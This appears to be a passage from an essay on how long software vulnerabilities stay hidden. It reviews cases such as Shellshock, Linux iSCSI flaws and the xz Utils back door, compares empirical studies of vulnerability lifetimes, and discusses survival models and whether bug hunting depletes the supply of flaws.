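The errors in Linux's iSCSI code needed much less ingenuity to find. iSCSI lets a computer use disks and tape drives attached to another machine on the network. The code dates from 2006, and in early 2021 the security company GRIMM found three flaws in it. Ducklin, in *Serious Security*, explains them in plain terms:

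- The kernel copied text into a fixed block of memory with a function called sprintf, which doesn't check whether the text fits. Text that was too long overwrote whatever came next.
- The kernel used an object's address in memory as its identification number and showed that number to ordinary programs. Linux deliberately randomises where it puts things in memory, and the number gave part of the layout away.
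- The kernel could read past the end of a block of data, as in Heartbleed, which could expose other data or crash the machine.

Together, the overflow and the leaked address let a user with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Experienced C programmers know the dangers of sprintf, and a simple text search will list every use of it.

Most people never use iSCSI, which probably explains much of the neglect. GRIMM's researcher Adam Nichols called the code "a forgotten corner" of the kernel, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Vulnerable To Fifteen-Year-Old Security Bugs*. But Linux systems usually include thousands of optional modules (Ducklin counted nearly 4,500 on his own computer) and load them when a program requests them, so a machine could be attacked through a feature that nobody there had ever used. According to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege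 Escalation Bug* (2021), a nomination for an annual security prize, an ordinary user could cause the system to load the faulty code, and the attack worked on all workstations and some servers based on Red Hat, a major version of Linux.

Ducklin's explanation is that "everyone assumed someone would, and in the end, no one did". This is a guess about what thousands of people were thinking, but it fits the evidence better than any explanation that the flaws were hard to spot. According to LinuxReviews' *The Linux Kernel Had 3 Potential Root Access Vulnerabilities For 15 Years*, GRIMM reported them on 17 February 2021. The maintainers published fixes 18 days later, on 7 March.

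### A back door that lasted five weeks

All of these flaws were honest mistakes, but the back door in xz Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, was deliberate. In February 2024 a person who had become a maintainer of the project published a version containing the back door and pressed Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble and publish complete Linux systems, to adopt that version. The back door could have let its owner run commands on other people's servers through the program that handles remote logins.

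Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a back door in xz Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the compromised version was released. By then the back door had reached test versions of several distributions but few machines in regular use.

The back door lasted 34 days even though someone was actively protecting it, while mistakes that nobody protected lasted for decades. One reason is that the back door slowed every login, whereas the Bash and FFmpeg flaws had no effect until somebody sent the right input. Luck also mattered, since a half-second delay is easy to ignore and Freund happened to be measuring performance. A single exposed back door also cannot show how long back doors usually last, because the successful ones are still hidden.

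### How far these reasons generalise

| Case | Time hidden | Main reason | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock (Bash) | 25 years | Old code met strangers' text in a new setting | A researcher reasoned about how the feature probably worked |
| Netfilter leak (Linux) | 19 years | A repair created it, and only a rare sequence triggered it | A kernel developer traced a leak that a looped test can trigger |
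| SACK flaw (OpenBSD) | About 27 years | Two oversights looked harmless separately | An AI model searched the code |
| H.264 flaw (FFmpeg) | 16 years, or about 23 from the original error | Real video never reaches the marker value | An AI model searched the code |
| iSCSI flaws (Linux) | About 15 years | Few people used the code or looked at it | Security researchers examined it |
| xz Utils back door | 5 weeks | Deliberately planted | An engineer investigated a slowdown |

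In all but the last case, ordinary use rarely or never triggered the flaw. That is true of nearly all dormant vulnerabilities, so it can't explain why one lasts 15 years and another 15 days.

The other reasons might explain the difference, but the evidence for them is thin. People proposed them after the flaws were discovered, when a plausible cause is easy to find. The evidence also lacks comparison cases, such as a neglected module that turned out to be sound or a harmful fix that a reviewer caught within a week. The reasons overlap, too. Shellshock was due as much to neglect as to the arrival of the web, and the iSCSI flaws mattered only because Linux loads old modules on request.

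An AI system could make the same errors as a human programmer, such as checking one end of a range and forgetting the other, or fixing a deadlock and causing a leak. The neglect behind the iSCSI flaws, however, depends on how much code people and machines read, and that can change quickly.

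## How long flaws last, measured from code histories

A project's history records every flaw its maintainers have fixed, including those that never had a name or made the news. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of fixes and work out how long each flaw lasted, instead of relying on the cases people remember. It is easy to tell when a flaw was fixed but much harder to tell when it was introduced, and the studies disagree partly because they estimate the date of introduction in different ways.

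### Tracing a fix back to the mistake

Commits that introduce vulnerabilities aren't labeled as such, so researchers start from the fix, which they can often find through the CVE entry. They then work backwards with `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. If a fix rewrites five lines, researchers suspect the commits that last changed those lines before the fix.

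Blame often identifies the wrong commit. If someone renamed a variable on a line that had been wrong for ten years, blame will point to the renaming. A fix that only adds a missing check leaves no old lines to trace, which is why Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), ignored the 22.8% of fixes that only added code. Programmers also mix security fixes with other work. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (2022), describe a security fix in a commit labelled "UI update", which also changed the program's user interface. Tracing every line of such a commit flags many changes unrelated to the flaw. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 376 of their own results by hand, 68% were right.

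Suppose a fix from January 2018 traces back to five lines, three last changed in January 2010 and two in January 2015. Li and Paxson would use the most recent date, for a lifetime of three years, because they wanted a lower limit. An earlier tool, VCCFinder, would pick the commit that last changed the most lines, which gives eight years. Alexopoulos and colleagues average the dates, weighted by the number of lines, to get January 2012 and a lifetime of six years. They also trace the lines on either side of newly added code, so they can estimate a date even when a fix only adds a check.

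The researchers tested these rules on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced, most of them from the Ubuntu security team's records on Linux. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's rule underestimated that figure by 347 days, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117. The weighted average is nearly useless for any single flaw, because its errors have a standard deviation of 933 days. Across many flaws, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the margin of error shrinks to about 395 days for the average of 20 flaws and 176 days for 100. VCCFinder picked the right commit only about 40% of the time, although its developers had reported 96% after checking 96 cases by hand. Identifying the commit that introduced a flaw seems to be hard even for people who look carefully.

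Linux moved to git in April 2005, and its existing code entered the new history as a single commit. That commit gives only a minimum age for any flaw traced to it, so Alexopoulos and colleagues left such flaws out of the test.

### Eleven C and C++ projects

They then applied the weighted average to eleven projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVEs. They could link 5,914 CVEs to a fix and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them, using the known origins where they had them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, just under three years.

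| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser on which Chrome is based | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | Video and audio library | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| QEMU | Emulator that imitates a computer | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | Network traffic analyser | 1,834 | 1,475 |
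| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | Programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 3,169 | 3,236 |

Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for about three-quarters of the CVEs, so they dominate the overall mean. If each project counts equally, the mean rises to 1,943 days.

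Flaws lasted about two years on average in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL. The median OpenSSL flaw lasted 2,509 days, three times as long as Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw.

Flaws may last longer in some projects than in others partly because programmers rewrite the code at different rates. In the four projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined, the average lifetime of a flaw closely followed the average age of a line of code. Flaws were younger than ordinary lines, which the researchers take as a sign that looking for flaws helps. But the two measures would partly match anyway, because the age of the code and most of the estimated lifetimes both come from git blame. A file that programmers rewrite often will look young on both measures.

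Flaws fixed in later years also tended to be older, with the average lifetime rising by about 43 days per calendar year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and httpd, less certain in four projects with fewer data, and absent in Firefox, Wireshark, Tcpdump and FFmpeg. Part of the rise in Linux could be due to its git history starting only in 2005, which limits measured lifetimes to about six years for flaws fixed in 2011 and fifteen for those fixed in 2020. The rise is therefore not enough to tell whether the supply of flaws is running low.

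### A formula for survival

The lifetimes fit an exponential curve, the same shape that describes radioactive decay, better than the other curves that the researchers tried. With t in days, the share of flaws that last longer than t is

S(t) = exp(−t / 1501)

For Heartbleed, which lasted 828 days, t / 1501 is 0.552 and exp(−0.552) is 0.58, so about 58% of these flaws lasted longer. For Log4Shell, which lasted 3,062 days (8.4 years), the exponent is −2.04 and the share is about 13%. By the same formula, 78% of flaws last more than one year, 30% more than five years and 9% more than ten.

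The raw data match closely. Maintainers had fixed 40% of the flaws by 791 days and 50% by 1,081 days, so about 59% lasted longer than 828 days. They had fixed 80% by 2,574 days and 90% by 3,520 days, so about 15% lasted longer than Log4Shell. The comparison with Log4Shell is rough because Log4j is written in Java and none of the eleven projects is.

An exponential curve implies a constant discovery rate. Here, a flaw that is still hidden has about a 22% chance of being found in the next year, whether it is one month or eight years old. This is surprising because people would presumably find the easy flaws first and leave the hard ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the flaws within a project are about equally hard to find and are discovered in random order.

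The formula works up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, which covers 98% of the data. Beyond that it predicts more old flaws than the researchers found, because much of the code is not old enough to contain them, so it cannot show how unusual Shellshock was. It also describes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

### The flaws still missing from the data

When a five-year medical trial ends, doctors don't know how long the surviving patients will live, but they can count them and allow for them. Statisticians call such unfinished lifetimes right-censored. Software flaws are harder to study because nobody can count the ones that are still hidden. Data that lack the unfinished cases altogether are, more strictly, right-truncated. Iannone and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for right-censored data, but every vulnerability in their sample already had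 a fix, so the method could not correct for the unfixed ones.

Qu's study, published on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, measured how long kernel bugs lasted. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair to name the commit at fault, so she did not need git blame to find it. She collected 125,183 pairs of repairs and faulty commits from the kernel's git history up to January 2026. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. About 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

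Most of these are ordinary bugs. Only 158 of the records have a CVE number, though others were surely security flaws too. Some probably never reached a numbered release, because developers fixed them the month after introducing them.

Her figures don't fit a constant discovery rate. If bug lifetimes followed an exponential curve with a mean of 2.1 years, about 0.9% of bugs would last more than ten years, and she found more than four times that share. People found most kernel bugs quickly and the rest slowly, a pattern Alexopoulos and colleagues did not see in vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that bugs caught within weeks rarely receive a CVE number, so most of them never enter their data.

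Qu's first count covered only fixes from 2025 and gave a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, with 19.4% of the bugs lasting more than five. She attributes the difference from the full-history figures to very old bugs that people found that year. The full-history mean is probably also lower because the git history starts in 2005, which caps the measured lifetimes of bugs fixed in the early years. The oldest bug in her data, a buffer overflow in a tool for network hardware, lasted 20.7 years, the full length of the git history, so it may well be older.

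The censoring appears most plainly when she sorts the bugs by the year in which someone introduced them:

| Year introduced | Longest lifetime possible by January 2026 | Mean lifetime so far | Share found within a year | Bugs found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 9.9 years | 0% | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 12 years | 3.9 years | 31% | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 8 years | 1.7 years | 54% | 11,334 |
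| 2022 | 4 years | 0.8 years | 69% | 11,090 |

A bug introduced in 2022 could have lasted at most about four years by January 2026, and this limit contributes to the apparent twelvefold increase in how fast kernel developers find bugs. A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose programmers introduced a batch of flaws three and a half years ago, and the flaws' lifetimes follow the formula above, with a true mean of 4.1 years. People would have found 57% of the flaws by now, and the average lifetime of those would be only 1.5 years.

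Qu recognises this and proposes the share of bugs found within a year as a fairer comparison. She takes the rise in that share from 0% to 69% as real progress, but the 0% is hard to believe. If bugs from 2010 really lasted 9.9 years on average and people found them at a steady rate, they would have found about 10% in the first year, or roughly 100 of the 1,033. Finding none is much more likely to mean that developers were not yet using the tag in 2010 and 2011. Her data would then omit bugs introduced and fixed in those years but include those that survived until the tag became common. This is an inference from her numbers, because Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, credits the kernel developer Dan Carpenter with inventing the tag but gives no date. Late adoption of the tag would also explain why the table has so few bugs from 2010, and the possibility casts doubt on the 31% for 2014.

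The change from 2018 to 2022 is more credible, because the two years have similar numbers of bugs. But censoring also affects the share found within a year, since that share is calculated only from bugs found so far. Suppose people find 20% of the remaining flaws every year. Four years after a batch of 1,000 enters the code, they will have found 590, including 200 in the first year, so the share is 34%. After eight years they will have found 832, and the share falls to 24%. A newer batch can therefore show a higher share even if people are no faster at finding flaws.

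Grouping flaws by the year of the fix, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did for their trend, avoids this illusion but creates another. If a project keeps growing, programmers add more flaws each year, and the flaws available to find are mostly young. For *Securing the world's software* (2021), GitHub ran its automatic checker over five years of commits to several thousand popular projects. It found that a line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016, so more lines should mean more flaws. If the number of new flaws grew by 5% a year, for example, a mean lifetime of 4.1 years among fixed flaws would correspond to a true mean of about 5.2 years. Any growth would make the measured mean lower than the true one.

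The average age of the flaws fixed in a year also depends on which code people search. A search that concentrates on old code, such as the one in which an AI model found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, raises that year's average even though it removes old flaws from the code.

### Whether fuzzing made a difference

Modern fuzzers track which parts of a program each input reaches and use that to choose the next inputs. They spread through open-source projects from about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected vulnerability lifetimes to jump as fuzzers found old flaws, then fall as they caught new ones early. Because fuzzers mostly find memory errors, the researchers compared memory-related CVEs in Linux with all the others. Up to 2020, lifetimes in both groups followed the same upward trend, without the jump or the fall.

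Fuzzing may take longer than the researchers expected. Of the five longest-lived flaws in their test set, two were in the Linux drivers for USB devices and had lasted around 13 years. A kernel fuzzer called syzkaller found both. Each improvement in the tools exposes more old flaws. Syzkaller's users reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019 after resuming the work, and a different fuzzer later found more in versions of the kernel that people had already fuzzed extensively.

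The data also leave out many of the bugs that fuzzers find. Developers have fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by syzkaller, and most have no CVE number, often because the fix came before the next release. A flaw that a fuzzer catches in its first month will therefore probably be missing from the CVE figures, so it cannot lower the average lifetime. This may be the better explanation, and if so, the study shows little about how much fuzzing helps.

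In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) studied 44,102 reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes hundreds of open-source projects, and could trace about 8,100 of them to a likely origin. The median bug stayed in the code for 324 days. Developers took a median of two days to fix a bug once OSS-Fuzz reported it, so almost all of the delay was in finding it. OSS-Fuzz classed 21% of the reports as security-related.

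The median of 324 days for bugs found by fuzzing is less than a third of the 1,078 days for CVEs, but this does not show that fuzzing cuts lifetimes by two-thirds. The two figures come from different projects, most of the fuzzing bugs are not vulnerabilities, and they are the bugs easiest for fuzzers to find. Some of the 324 days may also have passed before a project joined the fuzzing service.

Qu's comparison within Linux has the same problem. On average, bugs last 1.4 years in graphics code and 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, but 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and factories. She thinks dedicated fuzzing probably explains the short lifetimes, but graphics code also has many attentive developers. One of them, Chris Wilson, fixed 1,242 bugs that were half a year old on average.

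### Types, severity and popularity

Li and Paxson found that some kinds of flaw last much longer than others. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into text input such as a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. If these differences reflect how hard each kind is to find, they could help reviewers decide where to concentrate.

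Alexopoulos and colleagues also found such differences in their pooled data, but not within Linux, Chromium or Firefox individually. They attribute this to projects differing both in the kinds of flaw they have and in how long flaws of any kind last. Errors of coding practice, such as infinite loops, had the longest average lifetime in the pooled data but the shortest in Firefox. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within the groups.

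That conclusion may be too strong. Li and Paxson reported that their result held when they balanced the projects against each other. Within Linux, Qu found that race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two activities, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for deadlocks. Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted bugs into six broad categories and put all timing errors in the same one, which could hide a difference like this. Qu's sorting is also rough, since she classified bugs by keywords in the commit messages and more than half of them fitted no type.

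Li and Paxson found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a vulnerability's severity score and its lifetime. GitHub, however, found that people disclosed critical flaws sooner than less severe ones, but could not say why.

Iannone and colleagues came closer to testing Linus's law by comparing how long vulnerabilities lasted with each project's number of GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks. They found only a weak correlation. Stars measure interest in a project, not how many people read its code, so this is evidence against treating users as readers of the code rather than against the law itself. Even developers who edit the affected file often miss the flaw. The median vulnerability in the sample survived nine changes to the affected files. In CivetWeb, a small web server, one survived 1,692 changes to a file of more than 19,000 lines, and the eventual fix altered two comparisons.

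Qu found that bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their author fixed them and 2.59 years when somebody else did. Authors know the code, which may help them find bugs sooner, but they are also more likely to still be working on the project in the first year than later. Bugs that last for many years would therefore usually be fixed by someone else even if authors were no better at finding them.

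### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it counts | Where the lifetime starts | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects | Latest change to the repaired lines | Median of 438 days for the typical project |
| GitHub | Published vulnerabilities in packages for six languages | Earliest version listed as possibly affected | 218 weeks (1,526 days) |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 CVEs in 11 C and C++ projects | Weighted average of the suspect changes | Mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 |
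| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 CVEs in 1,096 projects | Last change that contributed to the flaw | Mean 948 days, median 511 |
| Keller and colleagues | About 8,100 bugs that fuzzers found | Most likely faulty change | Median 324 days |
| Qu | 125,183 Linux bugs | Change that the developer who fixed it named | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |

The most important difference is between vulnerabilities and bugs in general. In Linux, Qu found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years for bugs in general, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 4.7 years for vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs cause symptoms that users report, and many are fixed before a release. Li and Paxson report that earlier researchers who checked Linux vulnerabilities by hand found an average of about five years, which supports the higher figure for security flaws.

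The starting date matters almost as much. Li and Paxson's figure is a deliberate underestimate, yet a third of all their CVEs had lasted more than three years. GitHub's figure is probably too long. Public notices often list a flaw only as affecting every version up to a certain number, so GitHub had to count from the first of those versions, and it warns that many flaws are much younger. Its 218 weeks are almost the same as the 1,501 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, but the agreement is partly luck, since the two counts cover different languages and GitHub's method tends to overestimate.

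A flaw's measured lifetime depends on which commit is counted as its start. Iannone and colleagues found that 61% of vulnerabilities took more than one commit to create, and that in those cases the first contribution came an average of 1,520 days before the last. They count from the last, when the flaw was complete. Counting from the first would add more than 900 days to their mean and roughly double it. The same choice decided whether the FFmpeg flaw was 16 or 23 years old. Counting from the last commit is fairer to reviewers, who could not have found a vulnerability before it existed, while counting from the first shows how long the original mistake was in the code. Neither figure is precise, because a third of the traced commits are wrong.

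Alexopoulos and colleagues provide the most useful figures for the base rate of dormant vulnerabilities, because they count security flaws and tested their dates against known origins. Their dating rule made the average lifetime 163 days too long for Linux but 38 days too short for Chromium. Growth in the code and the flaws still hidden both suggest that true lifetimes are longer than they measured. A larger distortion comes from leaving out most mistakes that reviewers and fuzzers catch within weeks, since these seldom receive a CVE number. The figures therefore describe flaws that slipped past the early checks, and cannot be used to estimate what share of all mistakes those flaws were.

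## Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

Code histories give lifetimes only for flaws that somebody found. They don't show how many are still hidden, or whether each repair noticeably reduces that number. Fixing ten flaws leaves attackers half as many to find if the library had 20, but changes almost nothing if it had 20,000, and the project's public record looks the same in both cases.

### When publishing a flaw pays

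In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, used this uncertainty to question a basic habit of security research. When a researcher publishes a flaw along with its fix, attackers learn about it too, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Publication reduces harm only if a criminal would otherwise have found the flaw and used it in secret. Rescorla compares three quantities: the cost of the attacks that follow publication (C_pub), the extra cost of a period of secret attacks (C_priv), and the chance p that a criminal finds the flaw if the researcher keeps quiet. Publishing lowers the expected damage only if

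p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret use would increase the damage by half, for example, p has to be above two-thirds. The value of p depends on the size of the supply. A criminal who finds ten flaws at random has an even chance of finding the researcher's flaw if the program has 20 flaws, but a one in 2,000 chance if it has 20,000.

Rescorla argued that publishing flaws may not be worthwhile even if criminals would eventually find them all, because people prefer harm later to harm now. If people discount future harm by 3% a year, his best-case estimate is that publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by criminals does at least 12% more harm than discovery by researchers. He doubted that the difference was that large, since heavy secret use of a flaw soon attracts attention. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he concedes that secret attackers probably choose more valuable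 targets, and a spy who uses a flaw sparingly may never attract attention.

### Whether discoveries slow down

If finding flaws uses up a fixed supply, people should find fewer each year. Rescorla tested this with 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, dating each flaw by the release of the earliest version it affected. He followed four programs (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and saw no clear decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined clearly. Pooling all the data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but he regarded that as a best case, because programs released late in the period could not yet have any old flaws to find. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, summarized his result by calling the supply of security bugs "practically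 inexhaustible".

That is stronger than his data allow, because failing to detect a decline does not show that there was none. The line he fitted for Red Hat Linux fell by 0.63 flaws a quarter, which is steep for a program with 51 flaws in under three years. But the counts varied so much from quarter to quarter that chance alone would produce a slope at least that large about one time in six. The data could not rule out either his best-case curve, which implies 1,521 flaws in all and only 130 still unfound, or a steady rate of discovery, which implies no visible limit.

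In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to date flaws more accurately in a single system, OpenBSD. They argued that ICAT often omits old versions from its lists, which makes flaws look younger than they are, so they checked earlier versions of the source code to find when each flaw was introduced. Over seven and a half years from May 1998, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were already in the version that OpenBSD released at the start. New code could not add to the pool these 87 came from. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the halves add up to 86), a drop too large to put down to chance. Half of the 87 still took at least 2.6 years to be found, counting only from the 1998 release.

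Ozment and Schechter then tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down. Only one passed their tests, and it estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

Nobody recorded how many people were searching OpenBSD, or how hard. Reports could have halved because people moved on to something else, and Ozment and Schechter say they could not correct for this. The same problem affects other projects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and in Tomcat, a web server for Java programs, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That may be because more people find more flaws, or only because more flaws need more people to fix them.

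OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since its developers are unusually concerned with security. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because, if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. But a decline in OpenBSD doesn't imply a decline in those projects. The decline was also slower than it first appeared. Using a smaller data set, Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had predicted faster depletion, and he later attached a note telling readers to use the new results instead.

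The main finding has held up over a longer period, though. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. On balance, the evidence favours slow depletion in code that people leave unchanged and keep searching. Rescorla's data are too noisy to be strong evidence against it.

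### New releases and ageing code

A slowdown is also hard to recognise because discoveries in a new release often start slowly. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, comparing the wait for each release's first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the further wait for its second. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, and the median release waited about one and a half times as long for its first flaw as for its second. If flaws were found at a steady rate from the first day, the first wait would be longer about half the time, and if easy flaws were found first, it would usually be shorter. The researchers call this slow start the honeymoon effect.

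Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn how a program works. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unnoticed through at least one release and is unlikely to have been obvious. Discoveries can therefore become more frequent even as the number of hidden flaws shrinks. People found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 119 in a year when it was about six years old.

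The evidence for the honeymoon is weaker than it looks from the 62% figure. Some companies shipped a new version with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues accounted for these cases, the median ratio between the two waits fell from 1.54 to 1.0, which means no honeymoon.

Android provides a larger test of what happens as code ages. Around 2019 its developers began writing more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin, which prevent most mistakes like the one behind Heartbleed, but they left most of the old code unchanged. According to Google (2024), memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, although most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages.

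Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life, so old code becomes safer by itself once programmers stop adding new flaws to it. Google claims that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. It calculated those figures by putting average lifetimes into the exponential formula, not by counting flaws. The average of 1,501 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured gives exp(1826 / 1501) = 3.4, and an average of 2.5 years gives exp(5 / 2.5) = 7.4. The calculation assumes that hidden flaws disappear as fast as the ones people have found, which is the point in dispute.

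The fall in Android's flaw count is better evidence of depletion than the formula. If the old code still had as many flaws as before, and hunters were searching it at their usual pace, the total should not have fallen so far. But hunters may prefer to examine recent changes, and Google says its parallel work on making the old code safer may have contributed to the fall.

### Catching up or falling behind

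Flaws that maintainers fix in later years tend to be older, and Alexopoulos and colleagues offer two opposite explanations. The optimistic one is that people fix flaws faster than programmers add them, so fewer of the remaining flaws are new and their average age rises. In 2010 a prominent kernel developer gave the journalist Jonathan Corbet this explanation for Linux, saying that new analysis tools were finding very old holes. The pessimistic explanation is that programmers add flaws as fast as ever, or faster, and the average age rises only because the code as a whole is getting older.

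The researchers favour the pessimistic explanation because the curve showing the ages of flaws when fixed stayed exponential as it stretched. If fewer new flaws were being introduced, they reason, young ones would become scarce among each year's fixes and the curve would gradually change shape.

This argument has a gap, because a sudden stop in new flaws would clearly change the shape of the lifetime curve, but a gradual decline might not. Suppose the number of new flaws falls by 5% a year, while each hidden flaw keeps the same chance of discovery. Older batches started out larger, so they supply a larger share of each year's fixes, and the average lifetime among fixed flaws rises from 4.1 years towards about 5.2. The lifetimes still settle into an exponential curve. GitHub's finding that new lines of code were no safer in 2020 than in 2016 is better support for the pessimists, since most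 projects keep adding lines.

Despite this pessimism, Alexopoulos and colleagues see signs that parts of some projects have matured, meaning that people no longer find vulnerabilities there. In these projects, notably Chromium, the average age of the code rose faster than the average lifetime of the flaws. The two ideas are compatible, because new code can keep the total number of flaws up while the number in the oldest parts falls. They suggest that code older than a certain age might eventually contain hardly any.

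An obvious objection is that nobody is looking at the oldest code. They reply that people probably search old code and even older code in much the same way. The iSCSI flaws were in a neglected part of Linux, which makes this hard to accept as a general rule. The idea of maturity also fits poorly with their own formula, in which flaws gradually become rarer but don't end at any particular age.

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

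The same researchers think that the flaws within a project are about equally hard to find. Part of software-reliability theory, which predicts how often a program will fail as testers remove its bugs, assumes instead that some flaws are much harder to find than others.

Suppose a program has 800 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and nobody adds more. Each year, people find half of the remaining easy flaws and 2% of the remaining hard ones.

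| Year | Easy flaws left at the start | Hard flaws left at the start | Found during the year | Share of remaining flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 404 | 40% |
| 3 | 200 | 192 | 104 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 | 184 | 29 | 12% |
| 8 | 6 | 174 | 7 | 4% |
| 11 | 1 | 163 | 4 | 2% |

The hunters are just as good in year 11 as in year 1, and no individual flaw has become harder to find. The discovery rate falls by 99% because the easy flaws are gone and nearly all of those left are hard to find. But 164 of the 1,000 flaws are still in the program, so anyone who looked only at the discovery rate would wrongly think it was almost clean.

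Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out in 1996 how bad such a mixture can be. A flaw with a discovery rate of r per year is still hidden after t years with probability exp(−rt), so it adds r × exp(−rt) to the number of discoveries expected per year at that point. If r is large, somebody has almost certainly found the flaw already. If r is tiny, hardly anyone will find it this year either. The contribution is greatest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t), with e ≈ 2.718. So a program that began with N flaws, in any mixture whatever, can yield at most

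N / (e × t)

discoveries per year after t years of steady searching. For 1,000 flaws and ten years, that is about 37 a year. (Bishop and Bloomfield were concerned with failures in use, but the same arithmetic applies to discoveries.)

Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball argued in 1999 that the failure rate of a large system falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the total testing time. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much testing. In Rescorla's summary of their argument, testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone.

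The one model that passed Ozment and Schechter's tests belongs to the same family. In its standard form, early repairs lower the rate of discovery more than later ones do, and in the long run the rate falls in inverse proportion to time. They estimated a rate of 0.051 reports a day at the start and 0.024 at the end. If the curve through those two points continued, people would report about 50 more of the original flaws in the following seven and a half years. That is more than the total of about 42 remaining flaws implied by the 67.6% estimate, so the percentage deserves little weight.

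A mixture of easy and hard flaws could also reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Rescorla himself thought it likely that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while hunters barely touch the many others. Reports in OpenBSD would then fall as people found the easier flaws, as Ozment and Schechter observed, even if many harder ones remained. The OpenBSD flaw in selective acknowledgements, which dates from 1998, went unreported throughout their study and for two decades afterwards.

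Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no sign of a mixture of easy and hard flaws, but there might be one that doesn't show up in their data. In the example, only 37 of the 836 flaws found in ten years are hard, so a catalogue of them would look like a single class. Which flaws are hard also depends on the method, since a new tool such as syzkaller can find more flaws in code that seemed exhausted.

### Finding the same flaw twice

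Another way to estimate how many flaws are still hidden is to see how often separate people find the same one. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking how many of the next catch have marks. If people find flaws at random, others are as likely to find a flaw that one person is keeping secret as any other hidden flaw. So if others find 100 flaws a year in a program, including 5% of the secret ones, the program has about 2,000 hidden flaws.

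For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained a rare dataset of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had collected them. These exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. The two figures don't fit a single constant rate, because an average life of 6.9 years would require a yearly rate of about 13%.

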